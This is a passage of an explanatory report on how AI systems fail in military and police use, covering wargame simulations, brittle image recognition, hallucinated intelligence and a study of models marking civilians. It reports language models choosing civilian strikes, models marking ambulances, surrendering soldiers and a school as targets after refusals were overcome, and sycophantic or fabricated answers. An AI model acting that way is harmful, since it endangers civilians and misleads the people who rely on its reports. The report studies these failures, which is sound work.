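In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or refugee camp. Another five were strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces and may sometimes be lawful targets. Drinkall counted both kinds.

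| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About a sixth | 14.77 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in only about 1.4% of them. That rate is still alarming, because the principle of distinction forbids attacking civilian targets at all. The strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall used past conflicts to estimate how many deaths to expect from a strike on each type of civilian and dual-use target, and the average rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

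To test for regional bias, Drinkall divided the crises equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and kept everything else the same. The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe, while LLaMA-3.1 chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe. GPT-4o showed no significant regional difference.

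These results are weak evidence of bias. With only ten simulations per model in each region, the study could have missed a real difference in civilian strikes. The differences in dual-use strikes may have a cause other than bias, since bridges and railway stations are more natural targets in a land war than in a dispute over a sea. The long list of strikes may also have encouraged aggression. Drinkall did not compare the models with human officers.

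Drinkall's simulations did not name the countries, so they could not show whether models treat particular countries differently. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Poli-Bias* with seven newer models that anyone can download. They wrote legal scenarios in which one country wrongs another, then swapped only the countries' names. Another language model scored the difference between each pair of answers from 0 to 15. For all seven models, the difference was 0.5 to 2.1 points larger for countries in conflict or political tension than for invented or uncontested ones. The average difference was largest for China and Taiwan, followed by Russia and Ukraine.

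Some of the gap arose because models dismissed a scenario as false for only one of the two countries. The models were also analysing law, not choosing targets. Still, an officer who asks a model whether an action was a war crime could get a different answer for an enemy than for an ally.

Research on police dispatch suggests that such bias matters most when there are no signs of a threat. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave 11 language models transcripts of emergency calls that were identical except for one detail about a person's religious appearance, sex or race. The detail changed the models' classifications about 14 times as much when the call contained no signs of a threat as when it did. Religious appearance had the largest average effect. If targeting software behaves similarly, bias will affect its classifications much more when the only evidence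 is a man standing beside a lorry than when someone is firing at soldiers.

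## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in new conditions?

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those of training and testing. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, meaning that the data the system receives in use no longer resembles the data it learned from. Even an unbiased targeting system could be brittle, failing equally for everyone when it snows. The same shift can make one detector unusable while barely affecting another.

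### Learning the wrong clue

Training strengthens a model's reliance on any feature that helps it label its examples correctly, even if the feature has nothing to do with the target. Suppose an army's drones took most of its tank pictures early in the morning and most of its pictures without tanks at noon. Long shadows then predict the label "tank" almost as well as turrets do, and the model will probably rely on both. The test won't reveal this if the test pictures come from the same flights. But on a winter afternoon, when everything casts a long shadow, the model may mark barns as tanks.

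The models in Maven, the American object-recognition programme, had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the programme. The models had probably learned to find people partly by their contrast with the background, which was dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan and thick green jungle in the Philippines. Jungle also hides people better, which may explain some of the drop.

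A change in camera angle can also make a system fail. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program from 2021 that looked for missiles. It did well on data from one sensor but was right only about 25% of the time when the angle changed. In a 2020 report summarised by Fudzilla, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, attributed this kind of failure to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Developers of driverless cars can collect the missing views, but armed forces may have a great deal of overhead imagery and very little other imagery.

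The Air Force program also gave no sign that it was failing. Its confidence stayed at 90%, and the general who described the test called it "confidently wrong", according to Military Times. A confidence score depends on how strongly a picture matches patterns from training. If training included no unfamiliar pictures, the program did not learn to give them lower scores. Acting only on scores above 0.90 therefore does not protect an operator against errors caused by a new camera angle. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but they can tune it only on the kinds of unfamiliar input they think of.

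### How a test average can mislead

In an invented example, a detector is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in snow. Its developers test it on pictures from a country with a mild climate, and an army then uses it in a winter campaign.

| | Share of pictures with snow | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 5% | 87% |
| Campaign | 60% | 54% |

If *s* is the share of pictures with snow, then

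overall accuracy = (1 − *s*) × 90% + *s* × 30%.

The detector is the same in both rows, and only the mix of weather has changed. The test average mostly measured the detector's performance in clear weather. Of 1,000 test pictures, only 50 would have shown snow, and the detector's 35 mistakes on them would have been easy to overlook among 130 mistakes in all.

This is the mild form of the problem, because the developers' test included some snow. If they recorded the weather in each picture, the army could have put its own forecast into the formula and predicted the 54% before deployment. If the test contained no sandstorms, the 87% would not measure performance in them, and the army could not calculate that performance from the test results.

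### Weather, enemies and goals

Weather, terrain and sensors change without anyone intending to disrupt the system. Many of these changes recur, so footage from one winter helps prepare a system for the next. Replacing a camera is a less obvious change because the new one may alter the sharpness and colour of every picture at once, while the scene looks the same to the people watching.

An enemy changes conditions on purpose. Soldiers cover vehicles with nets and branches, build decoys and move at night, as they did long before AI. If software finds tanks easily in open fields, the enemy will stop parking them there. Unlike snow, the new conditions that make the system fail come about partly because it worked at first.

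A system can also fail when pictures that look the same come to mean something different. If fighters start to travel in ordinary delivery vans, a detector that learned to treat vans as civilian will miss them. Retraining it to treat vans as military would put every delivery driver in danger. More pictures of vans wouldn't help, because the pictures don't show which vans carry fighters, so the army needs another source of information.

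A camouflage net hides a vehicle from both people and software, but an attacker may look for a change that misleads one particular model and that a person would hardly notice. Good results in bad weather are little evidence that a model can resist such attacks.

A badly specified goal can look like brittleness, but it is a different fault. The imagined drone that circles one patch to count the same truck repeatedly would do so in any weather. One way to tell the two faults apart is to return the system to its training conditions, where a brittle system recovers but one with the wrong goal keeps doing the wrong thing.

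### How accurate was Maven?

Public figures for Maven's image recognition are old and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts the system's accuracy at about 80% in December 2017, a week into its first combat trials, when it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building in drone video. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

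These numbers don't show that Maven got worse between 2017 and 2024, since the models, places and tasks differed. It is also unclear what "accuracy" meant in each case. A detector that finds 60% of the tanks with few false alarms is different from one whose alerts are right 60% of the time. The drop in accuracy in snow is more informative than either overall figure, because it comes from comparing the same system in different conditions.

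The comparison with analysts also doesn't settle who should do the job. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that five people might stare at one drone's video all day and still miss a lot. Software that is worse than an analyst on a single picture can be useful if nobody would otherwise have looked at that picture.

Maven's early models came from America's wars against insurgents. Developers trained some of them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to Shabibi. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, according to Manson. They also performed poorly on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, which are common in war but may be missing from training data.

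American staff responded by gathering more satellite images and having companies retrain the models overnight. The models then began to find vehicles in the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv. So brittleness can be repaired, sometimes quickly. But training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images. Images were easier to collect in this case because the United States had satellites over a column that was barely moving, which it could not count on in every war.

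Recognition on board drones has gone less well. Developers reworked Maven's algorithms for drones and fed them many images of Chinese ships. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but as of March 2026 Manson described automatic target recognition on these drones as unsuccessful so far. Part of the difficulty was organisational, including late deliveries and having to fit the same software to many kinds of drone. Some American planners would accept weaker software at sea, arguing that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone. The software would still make as many errors, and they would do less harm only if the civilians had actually left.

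No comparable figures are public for the models that American forces used in Iran in 2026. These models may be much better than the ones from 2024. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Manson, complains that the government won't tell the public how well its AI performs in battle.

### What self-driving cars showed

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because American companies must report their crashes, while armed forces rarely publish theirs. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026), written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, sorts California crashes from 2023 into four groups.

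| Kind of crash | Share | Example | Expected by developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the driver behind runs into it | No |
| Unexpected action by others | 33% | Another car knocks a pedestrian into its path | No |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or drives into a flooded road | Yes |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sees a cyclist but steers badly around them | Yes |

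The two kinds developers had expected made up only 17% of the crashes. The others became apparent once the cars were on real roads. The main lesson for weapons, according to Cummings, is that an armed force may never discover how its system fails if it tests only in simulation.

The worst case involved a car from the company Cruise in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street at night and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car. The car's software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier, but the car sped up instead of slowing down. It then braked hard, hit her and stopped. It had no sensors to detect anything underneath it and its software did not keep track of her, so it moved towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, but here a person was under the car, a possibility that a human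 driver would probably have considered.

"Possible false detection" is an inference from someone hitting the car from behind. Such crashes make up around 30% of crashes among human drivers, and Cummings treats these cars' higher share as a cause for concern. But a car that rarely caused other kinds of crash would also have a high share of these, even if it had very few crashes in total. The figures show which failures surprised the developers, but they don't establish whether the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

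Cars are also an imperfect comparison for weapons. A car has to cope with everything on a city street, while a missile might only have to tell a warship from open sea. But other drivers aren't trying to deceive the car, as an enemy might try to deceive a missile. Cummings notes that most AI in weapons today follows rules that programmers wrote, so the lessons from cars mainly concern the data-trained systems that armed forces are now adding. They seem to apply most to weapons meant for use among civilians, who often do unexpected things.

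### The snack packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school district used software from Omnilert to search its camera video for guns, and the software flagged Allen as possibly holding one. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

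| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software raises an alert, and Omnilert's own staff check the image and pass it on |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal, who has not noticed the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives |

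Eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed Allen and three friends, according to the lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026. The officers found no weapon. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the complaint.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and found, according to The Banner, that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as the packet. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen held it. Its spokesperson said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw the image that evening, said it looked like a bag of crisps. The lawsuit alleges that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%.

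False alarms were routine. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of what the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required a call to the police. Out of 10,000 initial flags, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would require a call. Some of the other alerts showed replicas or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes. But because guns at school are rare, even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms.

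It is doubtful that this was brittleness. The evening light may have made the software less accurate than usual, but nobody has published the daytime and evening error rates needed to show that. The software may have made this kind of mistake every week. The handling of the alert made this one dangerous. Fifteen people received it, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it on a phone and enlarged the picture, which the inspector general found could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. In Charles County, another Maryland district that uses the same product, alerts go only to the security team, whose head said the district had had no false positives.

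The inspector general also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it looks at objects and not at race. But face recognition algorithms can make more mistakes about some groups without using race as an input, and a gun detector could, for example, do worse on dark hands in poor light. Testing this would require comparing false alarms across groups. Allen's grandfather separately questioned whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen and his friends had been white, which no test of the software could settle.

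### What trials of weapon detectors show

Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) found little or no empirical evidence that such detectors have prevented shootings in real schools. In January 2025, Omnilert's software was running at a Nashville school when a student shot and killed another student. It raised no alert because the gun was never in view of a camera running the software, a limit of the installation that better recognition would not have changed.

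*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) cites a success in one district, where a system identified six real firearms. It is hard to judge how well the system performed without knowing how many false alarms it raised there and how many guns it missed.

A high school in Pennsylvania spent months testing sensors meant to detect hidden weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the software confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The superintendent said it was "not near 95%", and the school switched it off. The company blamed "environmental challenges", which suggests brittleness, but it released no figures showing that the system worked well in another building.

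### How errors build up along a chain

Military systems often link several programs, each using the output of the one before. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that errors pass from one algorithm to the next and end in civilian deaths.

Suppose that one program finds a vehicle in drone video, another identifies its type, another calculates its position and the last checks that position against a list of protected sites. Each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four are right

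0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66%

of the time. With ten such steps, the figure would be 35%. A supplier of any one program could truthfully advertise 90%.

Independence means that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Fog breaks this assumption because it can spoil the picture for several programs at once. If all four programs always failed on the same foggy pictures, the whole chain would be right 90% of the time. If no two ever failed on the same picture, their 10% failure rates would add up to 40%, and the chain would be right 60% of the time. The true figure must be between 60% and 90% as long as each program is 90% reliable in use.

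A program may be less accurate in a chain than in its own test. Developers often test each program separately on clean inputs, such as images with the vehicle centred in the frame. In use, the program that finds vehicles may pass on images in which they are half cut off. This counts as a success for the finder but makes the next program's task harder. If each of the last three programs is right only 80% of the time on the inputs it receives, the chain's accuracy falls to 46%, below the range that the separate tests implied. This drop shows up only when the whole chain is tested.

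When several reviewers check an alert, a false alarm gets through only if all of them miss it. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of false alarms would together let through 1% if their mistakes were independent, but often they aren't. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's software and staff judged the same misleading image, and both wrongly concluded that it showed a gun. Similarly, at a Florida middle school, software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a clarinet. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company's analysts are supposed to confirm each alert, yet the school still went into lockdown. A second reviewer helps most when they have different information, such as a view from another camera.

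### Do larger models solve the problem?

The most common reply is that brittleness is a problem of small models trained on narrow data. A vast and varied collection of images includes snow, jungle and odd angles, so fewer conditions are new to a model trained on it. Such a model can usually also learn a new kind of object from fewer examples, which would make retraining during a war much faster.

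This is largely right about natural variety, and some criticism of AI in weapons is out of date. Cummings argues that generative AI is unsuitable for weapons partly because it reasons poorly about space, and cites tests of GPT-4 and other models from 2023 and 2024. Current models are much better at spatial reasoning, so those tests are no longer good evidence. Language models may have other failures of their own, such as inventing facts.

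But a larger model can't learn from data that nobody has. The internet contains millions of photographs of snow but very few thermal images of a particular army's new missile launcher from directly overhead. A larger model doesn't help with the delivery vans either, because the picture doesn't contain the answer. A cheap drone may also have to run a smaller model than the one that did well in the laboratory, because its computer and battery are limited.

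Better generalisation makes failures rarer but does not show when the remaining ones will happen. If a detector fails whenever it snows, a commander can ground it in snow. A detector that works in snow but fails under some unusual mixture of smoke, low sun and a new paint pattern is better on average, but it is harder to write a rule for when to ground it.

### Testing for a war that has not happened

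Even known conditions require a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure for each set of conditions. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three camera angles make 60 combinations, so testing each to this standard would take about 180,000 trials. Testers can run fewer trials by assuming that a system will perform similarly in similar combinations, but that assumption fails when the system is brittle.

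Other relevant conditions can't be tested because they don't exist yet. An army has no pictures of future vehicles and can't know which tactics the enemy will adopt after the first month of a war. Governments also hide their best equipment until they need it. In exercises, the army's own soldiers play the enemy, and because they know the safety rules and want to finish, they may not fight as a real enemy would. Simulators can't supply conditions that their designers haven't imagined.

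Car companies could learn from each crash because their cars drove the same streets every day and investigators could reach the scene. A weapon may go unused for years and then be used in thousands of real decisions in a week, in places where nobody can safely check the results. The retraining in Ukraine shows that an army can adapt quickly once it has data from the war, but those data arrive only after the fighting has started, when the software may already be helping to choose targets.

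## Do language models bring new kinds of error?

A tank detector does one job, so its testers can at least list the conditions in which it has to work. The same language model may be used to summarise an intercepted phone call, identify a ship's cargo and draft a report, and testers can learn little from its error rate on one task about its error rate on the others. The model can also turn one mistake into a page of fluent official prose, with names, dates and reasons.

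Armed forces already use language models on a large scale. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that, according to the Pentagon, more than 1.3 million personnel had used its platform GenAI.mil and had entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. If one answer in 1,000 contained a serious falsehood (a hypothetical rate), 10 million prompts would produce 10,000 such answers.

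### How a model comes to state a falsehood

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next, using probabilities learned from an enormous amount of text. If thousands of documents give the same date for a battle, that date gets nearly all the probability. If the battle is obscure, many dates may get similar probabilities, and the model may write one of them anyway, in a sentence that reads just as smoothly. Many people call this hallucination. Here, "fabrication" means adding a factual detail that no source supplied, and doesn't imply any intention to deceive.

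Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that some error is unavoidable because these models rely on statistical inference, not verification. That is true of tank detectors too, and it doesn't explain why a language model guesses when it could admit that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put part of the blame on the way developers grade models. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing earns on average

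*p* − *k* × (1 − *p*).

Most tests deduct nothing for a wrong answer, so even a wild guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a test gave one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and deducted nine for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 90% likely to be right. An intelligence service would want a penalty closer to this, because a gap in a report usually does less harm than an invented fact.

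Many systems now search for documents before they answer and give links to them. This probably prevents many fabrications and makes others easier to find. But a model can still misread a document, or cite one that doesn't support the claim.

Language models also tend to agree with their users too readily. Developers adjust a model's behaviour partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this tendency in all five assistants they tested. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the assistants became less accurate, and some withdrew correct answers when the user merely asked whether they were sure. Those assistants are old, and developers now test for the problem, but in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a public update to its GPT-4o model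 because it flattered users.

An analyst who asks a language model "Could this valve be for enriching uranium?" rather than "What is this valve used for?" may get a list of reasons why it could, even if the valve is far more common in dairies. The analyst may then take the list as independent support for a suspicion that was already in the question.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine information about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, including details from the ship's manifest (the list of goods on board). The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the error for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

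The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, commanders are used to treating such documents as reliable. The reformatting added no evidence, but it hid the fact that a chatbot had written the claim, which readers would have seen in a chat window.

US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports that two of CNN's four sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, while others confirmed that aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials checked the underlying data again and found that it didn't support the identification. They also learned that the claim had come from a chatbot, and called off the boarding.

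Much about the case remains unknown. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Nobody has published the ship's name, the date or the material that the chatbot misidentified. TechRadar adds that it's unclear what checks the report went through before it spread, and whether the analyst knew about the misreading. Accounts differ on where the chatbot got its information. Ynetnews reports that the system combined public information with intercepted communications from government databases, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst supplied both. If the analyst supplied everything, investigators could give the chatbot the same material again and see how often it repeats the mistake.

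CNN's story relies on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command answered its questions. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

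Ships carrying parts of nuclear weapons are so rare that even a very accurate chatbot would be wrong about most of the ships it flagged, just as most of the station camera's alerts were wrong. Officials therefore need other evidence before they act, however convincing the chatbot's report sounds.

The military had no single set of rules for verifying such information before using it in operations, according to Ynetnews. Veteran intelligence officials also complained of growing pressure to produce reports quickly. One source said similar falsehoods had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence services, but nobody has published a count.

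### What happened when Vals asked models to find targets

On 17 November 2026 Vals, an American company that evaluates AI models, published a study by its researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, who tested whether 14 commercial models would pick out military targets in images. *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV, describes three main tests. Two used synthetic scenes resembling the war in Ukraine, and the third used real satellite images of Minab, the Iranian town where a missile strike destroyed a school in February.

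In the first test, the researchers ran nearly 400 simulations. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that they created almost 200 camera views from attack, bomber and reconnaissance drones. The figures below come from plain requests with no cover story.

| Model | Company | Responses that marked at least one target |
|---|---|---|
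| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% |

These percentages may include responses in which the target was a soldier or a military vehicle, so they don't measure how often models marked civilians. News reports give examples of models marking civilians, but no rate. According to NDTV, Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 separate civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering.

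The second test gave models images of the same people before and after a simulated strike. In many cases a model kept marking civilians as targets after the images showed them wounded or dead. In one run, Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults, who were either civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children before refusing to continue.

For the Minab test, the researchers asked each model 32 times to find military targets in satellite images from 2024 and 2025. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of the 32 trials (69%). NDTV describes this as double the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it. The images showed the wall between the school and the neighbouring military compound, and one showed children in a playground.

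The difference between Anthropic's model and OpenAI's models is much too large to be due to chance. But OpenAI's zero doesn't show that its models recognised a school, because a model also scores zero if it declines to mark anything. The researchers often overcame refusals, and when they did, all three OpenAI models marked the school in some trials. A low rate on plain requests may therefore reflect caution more than better recognition.

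Vals's counting method may also have raised the rates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that a trial counted if a marked point fell within the school's outline or a box covered the building. A model that drew one loose box around the whole military compound might have covered the school without singling it out. That would be a different mistake, although striking everything in the box would still hit the school.

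Anthropic's models have become more likely to mark targets. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one in 6% of its responses to satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. The rate for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell from 44% to 13%. Vals links Anthropic's change to a new version of the document that sets out how Claude should behave, published in January 2026, which puts less emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but much else changed between the two models. Marking something in these images also isn't always a mistake, since there was a military compound next to the school.

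Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said the requests in the study were "very clearly" against its rules, which have barred the use of Claude in targeting software since October. It added that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google also said they prohibit such uses. Anthropic and OpenAI are both developing further safeguards. According to Vals, no automatic filter blocked any of the researchers' requests, although the same companies filter requests about biological weapons.

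We can infer little from the study about error rates in a real war, because Vals tested commercial models, not the versions companies adapt for governments, and left out legal checks and human oversight. The study is also not evidence that Claude chose the school for the actual strike. General-purpose models are still too slow to steer a drone, according to UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets*. Vals is more worried about people using them to label large amounts of combat video, which developers could then use to train faster targeting software. That software would inherit any consistent labelling mistakes.

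### The football match that never took place

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, played Maccabi Tel Aviv at home on 6 November 2025. Maccabi's supporters were not allowed to attend, partly because of risk assessments that West Midlands Police had given to a local safety group. One police report stated that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023.

The two clubs have never met. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, as Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, pointed out in remarks quoted by Commsrisk. The false sentence was more believable because it contained the date of a real West Ham match. Mann would have expected anyone writing a proper intelligence report to ask London's police how the reported match had gone, and one phone call would have revealed that it never took place.

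Craig Guildford, the chief constable, repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI. Weeks later, Guildford admitted in a letter to MPs that the match came from Microsoft's Copilot, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision*. Guildford has since lost the job, and the police watchdog has been investigating the former chief constable and other members of the force.

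The invented match probably didn't decide the outcome, because the force's evidence would have been one-sided without it. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that the force had shown confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes (Police Professional, *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). The Home Secretary told Parliament that officers had consulted Dutch police about a match with serious violence but not police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where more recent matches had been more peaceful (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Sky News also found that the force had misrepresented what Amsterdam's police told it (Harris, 2026, *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*).

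A chatbot can make this kind of bias worse. Suppose an officer asks what trouble there was when Maccabi last played in England. The question assumes there was such a match, and the chatbot may give an opponent and a date even if there wasn't.

### Police reports drafted from recordings

Some American police departments use language models to draft ordinary incident reports. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells software called Draft One that turns a recording's audio into a draft for the officer to correct. Its main selling point is speed. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, and found that AI did not significantly reduce writing time. The trial covered only one department, so its results may not apply elsewhere, and it did not measure how many false details the drafts contained.

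In Heber City, Utah, AI software drafted a police report stating that an officer had turned into a frog. The local broadcaster Fox 13 reported that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The mistake was harmless because nobody could believe it. If the software had attributed a neighbour's words to a suspect, an officer editing the draft at the end of a shift could easily have missed the error.

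Outsiders can find such errors only if the police keep the drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One did not save the original version, so nobody could later tell which words came from the software. California now requires police to keep the first draft and to disclose when AI helped write a report.

### Is fabrication a fifth type of risk?

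The sorting questions for the four types give unclear answers in several of these cases.

| | Poor data | Biased outputs | Brittleness | Lack of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Unknown without the manifest | No evidence | No evidence | Officials stopped the boarding, but very late |
| School in the Vals test | No, the images were recent enough | One site can't show this | One site can't show this | Not tested |
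| Football match | Only if a missing fixture list counts | The officers' choice of evidence was one-sided | Unlikely, since the topic was ordinary | Yes, nobody checked |
| Frog | Yes, the recording included a film | No evidence | Possibly, because of the background sound | No, someone noticed |

The strongest reason to treat fabrication as brittleness is that it happens most where a model has seen few examples. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this. If one in five facts of some kind, such as people's birthdays, appears only once in the training text, they expect a model trained only on that text to get at least about one in five of those facts wrong. A tank detector trained on few pictures of snow fails there for much the same reason.

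The comparison is less helpful to a commander deciding when to trust the system. A commander can see snow, but an officer who asks a language model about a football match gets no similar warning, because the same ordinary topic can include both well-known and obscure facts. Fabrication also doesn't require any change in conditions, so a model may invent details as often in its developers' own tests as in a police station.

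Fabrication also doesn't fit well under poor data. A complete fixture list might have prevented Copilot's error, but if that makes it a data problem, so is every false statement, because someone could always have supplied the missing fact. Better training text offers only limited protection, because people rarely write down that two clubs did not play each other on a given day.

One could also call fabrication an ordinary error of a language model, like the mistakes a face search makes even in good conditions. But police can measure how often a face search is wrong and raise the score it requires for a match. A chatbot's written answer usually has no such score, and one page can contain 29 true claims and one false one.

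Some researchers already treat the failures of language models separately. The Dutch-initiated commission on military AI lists false but plausible outputs as a different problem from brittleness and poor data. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that systems built on the most advanced models could fail in ways that differ in kind from ordinary software defects. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, says that debates about human oversight distract from the fact that generative AI fabricates its outputs. A scheme that counted every fabrication as a failure of control would add to this distraction, because it would blame the reader for missing the falsehood and ignore the software that produced it.

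A fifth type therefore seems useful for systems that write. It would cover outputs containing factual details that no source supplied. The football match would fall under this type. The school in the Vals test would not, because the building was in the picture and the model misjudged what it was. The ship could be either. If the chatbot confused two similar names on the manifest, it made an ordinary mistake of interpretation, but if it added a component that appeared nowhere in its sources, it fabricated one.

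The new question is useful because it leads to a fix that the others don't suggest, which is to trace every claim to a document and read it. This would have exposed the false match in minutes, and would probably have caught the ship error whichever kind it was. But it makes the scheme less tidy, because the four original types apply, at least in principle, to a camera, a crime forecast and a chatbot, while the fifth doesn't apply to a camera. Investigators may also disagree about whether a strained inference counts as an invented detail.

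Excessive agreement fits within the existing types of risk. It mainly weakens human control, because a person who uses a chatbot to test a suspicion may only get the same suspicion back, better worded. It can also produce biased outputs if officers suspect one group more often than others and the model tends to confirm what they suspect. Separately, a model that picks targets for anyone who asks makes misuse easier, even if it marks every target's location correctly.

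## When does a machine choose the target, and what would count as human control?

An autonomous weapon system can strike a target without anyone reviewing its choice first, whereas somebody usually reads a chatbot's report, even if carelessly, before acting on it. People can still control the weapon by deciding beforehand what it may attack, where and for how long, and perhaps by watching it once it is active and stopping it if necessary. Governments disagree about how much of this control is enough.

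### Automation and autonomy

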